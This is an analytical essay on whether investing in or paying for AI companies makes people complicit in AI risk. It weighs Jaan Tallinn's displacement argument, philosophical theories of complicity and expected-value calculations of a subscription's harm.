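Jaan Tallinn has acted on the replaceability argument with much larger sums. He is an Estonian programmer who became rich from Skype and has feared AI since 2009. He was an early funder and board member of DeepMind, the British laboratory Google bought in 2014, and put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, a 2023 interview, he explained, "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." This applies the reasoning in George's case to an investment instead of a job. If somebody is going to own part of an AI company, on this view, it is better for the owner to be someone who worries about extinction.

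In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up AI development across the industry. By 2023 he thought the strategy had failed. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI, and he complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public.

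Tallinn called the attempt to steer the companies a failure. That doesn't show whether his money displaced anyone else's, because all of it could have taken the place of other investors' money without changing what the companies did.

There is some evidence that Anthropic could have found investors other than Tallinn. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the former head of Google was also among its earliest backers, investing when the company was worth $461 million. Forbes Kazakhstan (2026) says that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others, although in Semafor's account Tallinn made the first move. One of Tallinn's critics has suggested that venture capitalists were already interested enough for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars without him. But if his money was easy to replace,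 it added little, which would also weaken the complaint that he helped to build a dangerous company.

Salon (2024) accuses Tallinn of warning that a race to build AI could kill everyone while funding the companies in it. It reports that he put $25 million into Anthropic and led its $124 million round. If his money was part of the round, other people supplied the remaining $99 million. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms, and others join partly because they trust the leader's judgement. If the investors behind half of the $99 million would have stayed out without Tallinn, and nobody would have replaced him or them, his investment increased Anthropic's funding by about $75 million. If other investors would have immediately replaced all the missing money, it added nothing. The published facts fit either figure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without him.

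Even if the money was fully replaceable for Anthropic, it could still have enlarged the industry. An investor who loses a place in one AI company keeps the money and may well put it into another. Suppose that $20 million of Tallinn's $25 million displaced other investors, and that they spent half of it on rival AI start-ups. Funding for the whole industry then rose by

25 − 20 + 10 = $15 million.

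*R* was 0.8 for Anthropic but only 0.4 for the industry. Displacing careless investors does the most good when their money leaves AI altogether, but people who invest in AI because it looks profitable are unlikely to move to another sector, such as farmland. The displaced investors might also have funded a more careless company than the one they missed.

If the industry grows, the case for displacement depends on what the caring investor does with their position. Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. In April 2026 he said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that joining would have been a conflict of interest and made it harder for him to work with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he co-founded, which organised the pause letter. Instead he had pressed for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of an AI safety institute, to join the board. By 2026 he thought individual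 backers were losing influence as Anthropic grew. When Anthropic held back its powerful Mythos model that spring, he called it the first serious example of a company restraining itself, but said he had played no direct part in it. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

In the same interview, he described Demis Hassabis's plan for DeepMind, which was to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said this stopped working once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. He had funded one of those competitors himself. This doesn't prove that the investment was a mistake, since OpenAI had already narrowed DeepMind's lead, but the displacement argument leaves out this downside. Helping to start a company may add a competitor, which replacing an investor in an existing company does not do.

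Tallinn hasn't renounced the investment. In a written reply to the critic, he said that a world where he hadn't invested didn't seem obviously better to him. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, which is a separate justification from displacement. But he said on Hsu's podcast that people trying to help with AI can be much surer of having an effect than of having a good one. His demands have also become stricter. *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in December he called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) adds that he would let people keep using existing ones. A moratorium applies to every company, regardless of which investors own it.

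AI companies also use the replaceability argument about each other. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) points out that a developer has less reason to hold back a dangerous system if others will release one anyway. In a mild case from 2022, Anthropic kept its chatbot Claude from the public because its founders feared starting a race, and OpenAI then started one with ChatGPT, as Singh's profile of Anthropic in Open Magazine (2026) recounts. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, but it may have delayed it by some months, which matters if safety researchers needed the time.

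The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies each go ahead only because the other four will, each is right that stopping alone would achieve little, yet all five would stop if each could trust the others to do the same. Venkatesh sees the same pattern in the clothing trade, where a factory that treats its workers better loses orders to a harsher one, and suspects that the solution has to be political and collective. A further question, about complicity, is whether someone can share the blame for an act that others would have done anyway.

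### Buying from the less reckless company

A customer who picks the AI company they think least reckless relies on a smaller version of Tallinn's argument. Whether the argument holds depends mainly on what they would have bought otherwise. Suppose a dollar spent at the more reckless company does 100 units of harm and a dollar spent at the more careful one does 60. Someone who switches their subscription from the first company to the second prevents 40 units of harm per dollar. But someone who had no subscription, and signs up because the careful company makes them comfortable doing so, adds 60 units per dollar.

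Since the careful company has both kinds of customer, its average dollar changes the harm by

60 − 100 × *s*,

where *s* is the share of its sales that its rival would otherwise have made. This is George's calculation again. The company's sales reduce harm only if more than 60% of them come at the rival's expense. If its dollars were 90% as dangerous, the figure would be 90%, so a slight advantage in safety doesn't justify much new demand.

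Revenue figures aren't enough to determine *s*. According to The Decoder, Amodei has said that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. OpenAI was growing quickly too, so Anthropic can't have grown mainly by shrinking OpenAI. But OpenAI might have grown even faster without a competitor, and those lost sales would also count towards *s*. Measuring *s* would require finding out what Anthropic's customers would do if Claude disappeared. A programmer whose employer insists on an AI tool would probably use another company's the next day. Someone who pays for Claude to plan holidays might go back to a search engine.

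Even when a customer does switch to a more careful company, the net shift in business may be smaller than what that customer spends. The company that loses the subscriber can win someone else with a discount. If the careful company is short of computing power, it may have to tighten its usage limits to make room for the new customer, and some of its existing customers may leave for the rival. Market shares would then hardly change until the careful company could buy more chips.

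Growth might also make the careful company less careful. Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety, but he has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. If spending a dollar at Anthropic became as dangerous as spending it at its rival, switching would not reduce the danger. But companies have a reason to improve if they see that being reckless loses them customers. They can see this only if they know why customers left, and someone who switches because Claude writes better code gives them no evidence that customers care about safety.

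A buyer can check their own case by asking what they would do if the careful company closed. If they would switch to its rival, their subscription probably takes business from that rival. If they would do without, or if they already pay for both, their subscription adds to demand.

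## Complicity when one's own act changes nothing

Most people would refuse to eat at the best restaurant in town if the person running it had killed their family and escaped punishment, even though one more dinner would hurt nobody. The person who felt disdain for chatbots, while thinking that their own use made almost no difference, offered this as an imperfect analogy to explain the feeling.

Someone replied that ChatGPT's makers had been reckless, not malicious. The person who proposed the case answered that people would avoid the restaurant even if the owner had killed the family through recklessness. That seems right. If he had killed them by driving drunk, few of their relatives would eat there, because a drunk driver treats other people's lives as less important than his own convenience. But if he had been driving carefully and his brakes had failed without warning, the relatives might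 still find it painful to eat there, but they would have little reason to blame him.

Eating at the restaurant may be wrong, but it isn't complicity in the killing. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits, and nobody can contribute to a murder that is already over. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, sets aside profiting from past wrongs for a similar reason. A company that uses cheap infrastructure built by slaves may be compounding a wrong, but it didn't help cause it. The diner doesn't even profit from the murder. Their reason to stay away is probably loyalty to the dead, which a tourist who never met the family would hardly share.

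The harm people fear from AI is still to come. For a closer comparison, suppose instead that the owner is spending the restaurant's profits on a project that may kill the whole town, and that he is too rich for your bill to matter. Since no one has died yet, loyalty to the dead can't be the reason you should eat elsewhere, but the reason might be that eating there would make you complicit.

Budolfson gives a reason to want an explanation of complicity that doesn't depend only on effects. In his example, factory farmers deliberately raise more animals and waste more meat, so that no single purchase can affect them. If only effects mattered, the farmers' worse behavior would make their customers innocent. An AI company could likewise make its customers innocent by raising so much money that it no longer needed any particular one.

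### Joining in

Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes two everyday assumptions that make these cases hard. People think they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. Yet each member of a large group can often truthfully deny both. One of the philosopher Christopher Kutz's central examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have suffered just as much if any one of them had not taken part.

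Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, bases the airmen's accountability on the fact that they acted together. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, explains that on this view, people act together when they have roughly the same idea of a shared goal and each does something meant as a part of achieving it. Everyone who joins in shares responsibility for the results, even if they don't want the goal. An airman who hates the bombing but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge has still joined in.

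Katz doubts that this covers customers. In Katz's main example, a shopper named Carla sees a dress she likes at a national chain called Big Box and learns that child slaves made it. If she buys it, it's because she wants a dress. She isn't trying to help Big Box's staff make a profit, and she isn't acting with the other customers, whom she probably never thinks about. The philosopher Adrienne Martin argues that buyers do join a group whose function is to signal demand, and that the group makes a difference even if no member does. Katz replies that many people can do the same thing without doing it together.

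An AI subscriber is in Carla's position, since she is paying for help with her email and not to get a more powerful model built. Someone with an index fund is even less of a participant and may not know which companies the fund holds. But an early investor fits Kutz's description well, because he has heard the founders' plan and pays so that they can carry it out. On this view, it doesn't matter whether another investor would have supplied the same money, and his dread of the result hardly excuses him, since the reluctant airman felt it too. Jaan Tallinn, who backed Anthropic while worrying that he was adding to proliferation, would count as a participant.

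If intentions determine who is involved in a harm, it is hard to say anything about harms that nobody organises. *Complicity* has a separate chapter for these, and for people who help a wrongdoer without meaning to promote the wrong. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* uses the example of the greenhouse effect, where there may be no organisation or common intention, so only a causal link can identify the acts that matter. The same is true of subscribers, who differ from everyone else in that their money reaches the company.

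Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, accepts a weaker link, requiring only that the act could have helped. In a New Zealand case, a man called Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he went to stand watch outside without telling them, and someone else shouted a warning when the police came. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, so it convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even though the burglary would have gone the same way without him. A $20 subscription fee is also the sort of thing that could help a company build dangerous AI, however rich the company is. But Kutz thinks an accomplice also needs a state of mind directed at the other person's act. Larkin set out to help the burglars, whereas the subscriber isn't trying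 to help the company build AI.

### Help that wasn't needed

Gardner thinks complicity always requires a causal contribution, because accomplices affect the world through somebody else's wrong. A person who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the tools help him break in, even if he would have got in without them. If the tools don't help, the lender has only attempted to be an accomplice.

A person can contribute to an outcome without changing whether it happens. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man named Chen. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the throwers caused his death. Some philosophers of law explain this by defining a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. Suppose a measure needs three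 votes, and A, B, C and D all vote for it. The votes of A, B and C are enough to pass it, but those of B and C alone are not, so A helped to pass the measure. The same reasoning applies to the other three.

The subscriber contributes by this test. Customers cover most of Anthropic's operating costs, so her fee almost certainly paid for something, even if the company could have sold stock instead. The early investor also contributes, because his money paid for the first chips, even though someone else would have paid for them otherwise. The index-fund holder mostly bought shares from other investors, so any contribution is limited to a tiny effect on the share price.

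Some users contribute almost nothing to a technology's developer. The philosopher Julia Driver discusses shoppers who claim to consume only waste, and Katz compares Carla with someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind Big Box. Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on one's own computer is similar because the developer receives neither money nor conversations, though it might still mention the number of downloads to investors.

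It is harder to tell whether someone's money helped than whether their tools did. If two people each lend a burglar a crowbar and he uses only one, there is a fact about whose he used, but when a company spends half the money in its account, there is no fact about whose dollars it spent. The natural solution is to credit every payer with the same share per dollar. That brings back the average effect, but only as a measure of how involved each payer is, not of what would change if one of them stopped paying.

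Gardner also answers the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer may be right that the total would stay the same, but he has to answer for his own deals. He can defend them by pointing to the deals he prevented only if he made his own *in order to* prevent those. Tallinn's wish to "displace money that doesn't care" meets this condition, and so does George the chemist if he takes the weapons job to keep out a keener rival. An investor who bought for the returns and thought of displacement afterwards doesn't meet it. A good motive isn't enough, because Gardner thinks it also matters how bad the prevented deals would have been. People who judge acts only by their results will find the condition odd, since two investors with different motives can have the same effect.

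### Being slightly complicit

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that some ways of being mixed up in other people's wrongdoing are worse than others. The summary in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists what makes the difference. A person's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the other person was doing wrong. Their contribution depends on how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, whether they could reverse it, and whether they helped with the planning. Blame is then roughly

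responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution,

plus something extra for anyone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A person who doesn't share it at all can still be to blame.

The early investor scores highly on almost every factor in complicity. His money arrives at the start, he can't easily take it back, and the founders may consult him about their plans. The subscriber may know just as much about the danger, but she is one of millions, and other people will make many decisions between her payment and any disaster. Lepora and Goodin think both facts reduce a contribution. The index-fund holder is at least as far removed from any disaster, and often didn't choose the shares or know about them.

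Katz worries that multiplying in this way makes Carla's complicity in slavery almost vanish. Hardly anybody thinks it is wrong to turn on a gas oven, though doing so creates a tiny risk of killing someone. But the harm from AI could be large enough to offset how small each contribution is. Splitting the expected deaths evenly among all the dollars spent on AI gave the subscriber a share of 0.12 deaths a year. Here that figure measures her blame for being involved, not the number of lives she would save by cancelling, which would be zero if her fee changes nothing.

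Katz considers how much someone should give up to avoid slight complicity by varying the price of Carla's alternative. If she could get an equally nice dress from a fair employer at the same price, buying the slave-made one would be wrong. If the fair dress costs three times as much, and she has a low income and needs the dress for her daughter's first day at school, she may buy the slave-made one. If she could afford the fair dress but would rather spend the money on something else, Katz leans towards thinking she should buy the fair one, but isn't sure. An AI user who could do the same work equally well with a safer product is like Carla in the equal-price case, so even very slight complicity is a sufficient reason to switch.

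Katz adds reasons against buying the dress that don't depend on the size of the contribution. Knowingly buying it may conflict with Carla's own values, make her more indifferent to wrongdoing in general, or show disregard for the people who made it. Katz argues that even if Carla also campaigns against sweatshops, she could still show a little more regard by not buying the dress. But almost anyone could show a little more regard at almost any time, so this can't be a strong reason. It seems especially weak when applied to an AI safety researcher who pays for a chatbot in order to find its flaws.

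### Playing a part in a wrongful plan

Some acts seem wrong even though they change nothing. In *Why I am a Vegan*, McPherson describes a town bus with an honor system for fares. Enough passengers pay that the bus will keep running whether or not you do. Riding free therefore harms nobody, but it still seems wrong. McPherson defends the principle that people usually shouldn't seek to benefit by going along with the wrongful parts of someone else's plan. The meat industry's plan depends on customers, and someone who buys meat fills that role whether or not farms respond to the sale.

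The principle makes an exception for people who have no good alternative. In the Prindle Institute's (2022) example, Alice would be wrong to cooperate with a racist estate agent's plan unless she would otherwise become homeless. A programmer who would lose their job by refusing to use AI could make a similar argument.

McPherson's principle applies to the subscriber more easily than Kutz's does. If a company sells its current models to fund dangerous future ones, its plan has a role for customers, and she fills it for her own benefit. The index-fund holder has a smaller role but, as an owner, benefits more directly from the plan's success. The early investor's role is central. But an investor who gives away all the profits, or who invests only to keep out somebody worse, isn't aiming to benefit, so McPherson's principle might, oddly, excuse someone whom Kutz would hold responsible.

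Katz doubts that people can play a part in a plan if nothing they do could ever affect it. If all the other Nazis despised one Nazi and everyone ignored his propaganda, Katz would say that he was trying to be complicit and failing. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* raises the different objection that arguments from complicity give too little importance to reducing the harm. The case for going vegan ought to be weaker if all vegans together made no difference to animal suffering. Likewise, if AI would be no safer even after every worried customer cancelled, it would be strange for the reason to cancel to be just as strong.

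### Cooperation with evil

Catholic theologians have long distinguished two ways of helping a wrongdoer. In formal cooperation, the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and this is never permissible. In material cooperation, the helper assists without sharing it. According to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, material cooperation is permissible if the act isn't wrong in itself, the helper means well, and the helper has a weighty enough reason. The reason has to be weightier when the wrong is more serious or the help is closer to it. Theologians call help proximate if it contributes directly to the wrong, and remote if several steps come between them.

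A standard example is a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that fear of dismissal, or of the master's angry looks, could excuse the servant from grave sin. A servant who only cooked the master's dinner that evening would need a much weaker excuse.

The subscriber's cooperation is material and remote, and ordinary convenience is a good enough reason for remote help with a minor wrong. But she thinks the danger is about as grave as any could be. The doctrine requires a stronger reason when the wrong is graver and accepts a weaker one when the help is more remote, but it has no rule for weighing gravity against remoteness, so it doesn't settle how strong her reason must be. Many theologians also accept a weaker reason if the wrongdoer could easily have found help elsewhere, though the helper still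 needs one.

The early investor's cooperation is much closer, and may even be formal. If the wrong is training a system that endangers everyone, an investor who wants the founders to train it shares the intention behind that wrong, even if, like them, he doesn't intend a catastrophe. Similarly, a passenger who persuades a drunk friend to drive him home intends the drunk driving, even though he hopes they will arrive safely.

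In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann argued that universities are responsible for the harm done by companies whose shares they own. They thought a university should first use its votes and influence to correct the harm, and should sell only if the harm was grave and it had little hope of changing the company. By that standard, a Microsoft shareholder worried about the company's AI work should start by voting. Anthropic's public shareholders can rarely change an outcome, so they would have to consider selling much sooner.

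William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) contrasts the principle that people shouldn't invest in bad companies with the principle that they shouldn't enable others to do wrong. Irvine preferred the second. The two principles have different implications for index funds, because a fund may hold companies that its owner thinks are bad, but buying their shares from a stranger barely helps them. The implications also differ for innocent suppliers. Someone who buys new bonds from an electricity company so that it can power a reckless AI developer enables that developer without owning any of it.

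People who want to avoid bad companies altogether often worry about being tainted by them, apart from any worry about enabling what they do. Katz quotes the philosopher Kwame Appiah's description of the feeling behind some campaigns to sell shares: "Our holding of the shares taints us." Appiah thinks this makes sense only as a conflict between people's moral identity and what they choose to associate with. That conflict gives a worried shareholder a personal reason to sell, but not one that everyone has.

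### A harmless product with a dangerous successor

Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that people who concede they make no difference can't claim instead that they are supporting a wrongdoer. If buying a chicken doesn't affect how many birds a farm raises, then for the same reasons it doesn't affect the farm's profits, so the shopper hasn't benefited the farm.

This argument depends on a long supply chain, so it fits the index-fund holder better than the AI subscriber, who usually pays the developer directly. The subscriber's $240 a year adds to OpenAI's revenue even if its only lasting effect is to leave the owners slightly richer. She can therefore benefit the developer without making AI any more dangerous.

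Budolfson also thinks that a simple rule against complicity would forbid almost everything. Oil companies violate people's rights, and almost every product in a shop was transported with their fuel, yet most people think it is fine to buy canned vegetables. He instead asks how essential the harm is to the product. The more the world would have to change for people to have the same product without the harm, the stronger the reason not to buy it.

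Budolfson illustrates this with two skin creams. To make the first, a company painfully kills innocent people and extracts a substance it can't get any other way, with each death providing enough for about 100,000 bottles. The second is almost as effective, and its makers harm nobody directly. But they need more fuel and supplies, and misconduct by their suppliers brings the total harm per bottle up to the same level. Budolfson thinks most people would say that you must choose the second cream, even if one purchase changes nothing. For the same reason, a watch that workers made in an ordinary way under the Nazi regime is much less objectionable than soap made from the bodies of its victims.

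A chatbot's answer seems more like the watch. It can be produced without a catastrophe, and a law could let OpenAI keep selling today's model while forbidding it to train a more powerful one. Tallinn's proposed moratorium would do roughly that. On this view, there is only a weak reason not to buy the product, even if the company is doing something terrible.

But Budolfson adds that when people produce goods through a deliberate business plan, the essential parts of the plan become more closely tied to the goods. More powerful models may well be essential to OpenAI's plan. If investors didn't expect better products, they might not cover its losses, and today's ChatGPT might cost more or not exist.

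This stretches the principle, because Budolfson's cases involve harm done in making the product, whereas the feared harm from AI would come later. If a baker spends his profits on a bomb, his customers may be helping to pay for it, but the bomb isn't part of how he made the bread. The connection is closer when a company trains its next model on users' conversations, since using the product then helps make its successor.

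The early investor has a bigger problem, because his investment pays off only if the company builds much more powerful AI. Whether the *danger* is essential depends on whether anyone knows how to build such AI safely. Budolfson argues similarly that there is no longer a strong reason not to use medical knowledge from Nazi experiments on prisoners, because scientists could now easily get it another way, which they couldn't in 1942. An investor who thinks nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe should regard the danger as essential for now.

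Katz is stricter about harmless products from companies that do wrong. Suppose a government is carrying out ethnic cleansing but also supports the arts generously. Katz thinks an agency that gives this government money only for the arts is still complicit, perhaps because the gift lends legitimacy to everything the government does. One person's subscription lends an AI company very little legitimacy, but a contract with a national health service might lend it a lot.

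### Is anyone doing wrong?

A person can be complicit only if someone else does wrong. Slavery is plainly wrong, but with AI the supposed wrong is exposing people to a risk that may never materialise. Those who impose the risk may sincerely think it is worth taking.

A person can be complicit even if the catastrophe never happens. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, and so has the friend who gave him the keys. As Kutz notes, criminal law often works this way. Courts convict people of attempts that harmed no one. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a person can even be liable for trying to help someone commit a crime, even if that person never commits it. This leaves open whether people have a right not to face the risk, but if imposing it is wrong, it is wrong whether or not the catastrophe happens.

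When many people contribute to a harm, it may be less clear who is doing wrong. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, points out that genocide seems to be a wrong distinct from the individual murders that make it up, so it is hard to say how much blame each participant bears. If the danger from AI comes mainly from a race between companies, each company might say that its work adds little. A subscriber would then be contributing to one part of a larger wrong, as an arms dealer's supplier contributes to the arms trade.

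A developer's sincerity can affect how much blame they deserve. Suppose a developer thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster but will probably save far more lives than it puts at risk. If that is right, and people may take such risks on each other's behalf, the developer isn't doing wrong. If the developer is mistaken but weighed the evidence carefully, they may deserve little blame. But reckless people are often sincere too, especially when they stand to make a lot of money. Believing a gamble is good for people is also different from having their permission. A surgeon who is certain an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. No developer can ask eight billion people, and thinking carefully about what is good for them isn't a substitute for their consent.

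The developer's sincerity doesn't settle the customer's case either. Lepora and Goodin judge the customer by whether she believed, or should have believed, that the developer was doing wrong and that her payment would contribute. Another person's innocence can even make things worse. If you know that a car's brakes are broken and lend it to someone who thinks they work, you are to blame even though the driver is innocent. The customer's position is somewhat different, because AI developers have already heard the warnings, but she still can't excuse herself just by saying that they mean well. Her own uncertainty is a better excuse. If she thinks there is only a one in three chance that the developers are acting wrongly, she is less to blame for helping them than someone who is sure.

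The charge of complicity is weaker against people who fear AI but think the gamble is justified. Someone might give AI a 5% chance of killing everyone and still want developers to go ahead, in the hope of curing diseases. When they subscribe to an AI service, they don't think they are helping anyone do wrong, so they aren't being inconsistent, though they could be mistaken. Katz describes a version of Carla who buys from a website that falsely claims to sell fair-trade dresses. She contributes to slavery, but she isn't to blame because she reasonably believed the claim. The subscriber has heard the opposing arguments, so a critic could say they should have known better. To show that, the critic would have to argue about how dangerous AI is and who may decide to take the risk.

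## How strong a reason is needed as the risk grows

The critic of the AI fiction contest thought that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should need a better reason to pay for AI than someone who puts it at 1%. The critic therefore found it odd that some of the gloomiest forecasters were also among AI's keenest promoters. If the critic is right, the smallest benefit that makes a contribution permissible rises with the danger.

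### A default against contributing

The critic's argument starts from the principle that if a set of acts has negative expected value as a whole, then so does any act in it that we know nothing more about. The worse the total, the worse the starting estimate for each act, and the more good the act has to do to outweigh it. The critic treats carbon emissions this way, assuming that each one does harm and then allowing those that do enough good.

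This doesn't always hold, because the average effect of a set of acts can be far larger than the effect of one more act, as with Richard's T-shirts. The person defending the contest accepted the principle only for acts whose effects are independent and add up, which amounts to assuming that *m*, the ratio of the marginal effect to the average, is 1.

The defender also made up a parody argument against hugging. Hugging spreads disease, and some diseases become pandemics that kill millions. So anyone who cares about public health should avoid hugging by default, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. A hug provides only a moment's comfort, and if everyone put their own comfort first, the infections would add up.

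The critic answered that human contact does more good than harm in ordinary times, so the principle doesn't apply to it. In a severe pandemic it does more harm than good, and then people *should* stay away from parties. This is a good answer, because the parody counts the deaths from hugging but leaves out nearly all the benefits, while the critic was addressing people who think AI does harm even after counting its benefits.

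The defender's better objection was that the verdict depends on how acts are grouped. Ending all carbon emissions tomorrow would cause a famine worse than global warming, so all future emissions taken together do more good than harm. But if we count only the emissions that people go out of their way to make, the total effect is harmful. The critic replied that nobody is choosing between today's emissions and none. One person's choices slightly raise or lower the world's likely emissions, and lower is better across almost the whole likely range. That is true of carbon, but the reply replaces the total effect of a set of acts with the effect of one more act, which is what is disputed for AI.

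Grouping technologies causes the same problem for AI. The defender would give up all of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, to avoid the risk of extinction. The critic's principle therefore implies that the defender should not have praised Google Translate in 2017. But Google Translate also belongs to the group of translation tools, which are surely good on the whole. It seems sensible to use the narrowest group for which there is any evidence, though people will disagree about which group that is.

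People also usually know more about an act than which set it belongs to. A researcher who pays for a chatbot to find its flaws, for example, knows how her subscription differs from the average one. The defender thought this left the principle very weak. The critic agreed that it was only a default, but thought the people most pessimistic about the total should still be the hardest to persuade.

Someone who believes that money spent on AI does harm overall should assume that their own money does too, unless they find a specific reason to think otherwise. "It's only twenty dollars" isn't such a reason, because the starting assumption already accounts for the size of the payment. "I use it to test for dangerous behaviour" might be one, and so might evidence that losing the money wouldn't affect the company.

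### What simple weighing requires

The simplest rule is that a contribution is permissible if it does at least as much good as expected harm. For a subscription at $20 a month, with total spending of $2 trillion and a life valued at $10 million, the benefit it needs to bring is

$9.6 million a year × *p* × *m*,

where *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone. The $9.6 million is the harm the subscription would do if disaster were certain and every dollar did average harm.

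| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Benefit needed if *m* = 1 | If *m* = 0.001 | If *m* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $96,000 | $96 | $0.10 |
| 12.5% | $1.2 million | $1,200 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $4.8 million | $4,800 | $4.80 |
| 99% | $9.5 million | $9,500 | $9.50 |

If *m* is 0.001, a subscriber who gains $1,000 a year should keep paying at a *p* of 1% and cancel at 12.5%. The right decision for that person changes at a *p* of about 10%.

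For most people, though, *m* matters much more. Nearly everyone who worries about AI puts *p* between 1% and 99%, so their estimates differ by at most a factor of 99. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 figure of 20%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI ever outperforms humans at everything. The difference between a *p* of 10% and one of 20% is only a factor of two. Estimates of *m* run from about 1 to practically nothing, and each step to the right in the table divides the answer by a thousand. A person's *p* is therefore little help in deciding whether they should subscribe.

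The table also leaves out whatever good AI might do for everyone else. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for AI's benefits. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might prevent some of the many other things that threaten to wipe people out. If the benefits exactly balance the danger at 2%, only the danger above 2% counts against a subscription. At an *m* of 0.001, someone with a *p* of 12.5% then needs a benefit of about $1,000 instead of $1,200. Someone with a *p* of 1% needs no benefit at all, because they think money spent on AI does good on balance.

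The value put on a life might also depend on the size of the risk. People accept tiny risks of death for little money, but might refuse any sum to take a one in two chance of dying. For this reason, the judge Richard Posner used only $50,000 a life when discussing the small chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. At that value, the $1,200 in the table becomes $6. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life isn't worth less because it is less likely to be lost, and uses a standard $5 million, or $30 quadrillion for the six billion people then alive. The objection is stronger for AI than for the accelerator, since each payment adds a small part to a risk that the buyer thinks is large. If buyers used $50,000 a life for each small part and $10 million for the whole, they could approve every payment separately and together do 200 times the harm they had allowed for.

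### When disaster looks almost certain

A choice depends on how far the act changes the probability of disaster, which may have little to do with how high that probability already is. Simple weighing with a fixed *m* instead requires someone who is 99% sure of disaster to have nearly twice as good a reason as someone who is 50% sure.

Thornley (2026) illustrates the difference in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. A Pascal's mugging is an argument that asks for a sacrifice now in return for a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. Imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin if you hand over your wallet, and points out that the chance of hell is a full 50%. That is no reason to pay him, because the chance that he can do anything about it is still almost zero. (Thornley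 doesn't think that people who work on AI safety are in this position, since nearly everyone knows someone who knows someone who could reach a president or the head of an AI company.)

To see how the effect of a payment might vary with *p*, suppose that safety research has to reach a certain standard before AI becomes lethal. Nobody knows how high the standard is, and each dollar spent on AI development raises it slightly. If people's uncertainty follows the S-shaped curve that statisticians call logistic, a payment changes the probability of disaster in proportion to

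*p* × (1 − *p*).

An extra dollar changes the risk most when the risk is 50%, and very little when it is near 0% or 100%. At 99% the research will almost certainly fall short with or without the extra dollar, and at 1% it will almost certainly succeed. If someone who puts the risk at 12.5% needs a benefit of $1,200, someone at 50% needs about $2,700, and someone at either 99% or 1% needs only about $110. So a person who is nearly certain of catastrophe could have much less reason to abstain than a moderate pessimist.

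This result depends on a modelling assumption, and there is no evidence that the danger from AI follows this curve. Another reasonable assumption is that each dollar adds an equal chance of a fatal accident, as each extra round of Russian roulette would. The effect is then largest at 63%, and the person at 99% needs about $470. Both curves flatten near certainty, but the amount that person needs differs between them by a factor of four.

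People who are nearly certain of catastrophe also have a reason not to pay that neither curve includes. If nearly everyone is going to die anyway, the main harm a payment can do is to make them die sooner. If all of a $240 fee reaches development, each person loses about 0.015 seconds, which adds up to nearly four years of life across everyone. If a life of 40 remaining years is worth $10 million and only a thousandth of the fee has this effect, someone who puts the risk at 99% needs a benefit of about $950 to make up for the lost time. That is close to the $1,200 that simple weighing gives at 12.5%. Someone who thinks that losing a fraction of a second harms nobody can ignore this reason, but for anyone else, near certainty does not by itself justify subscribing.

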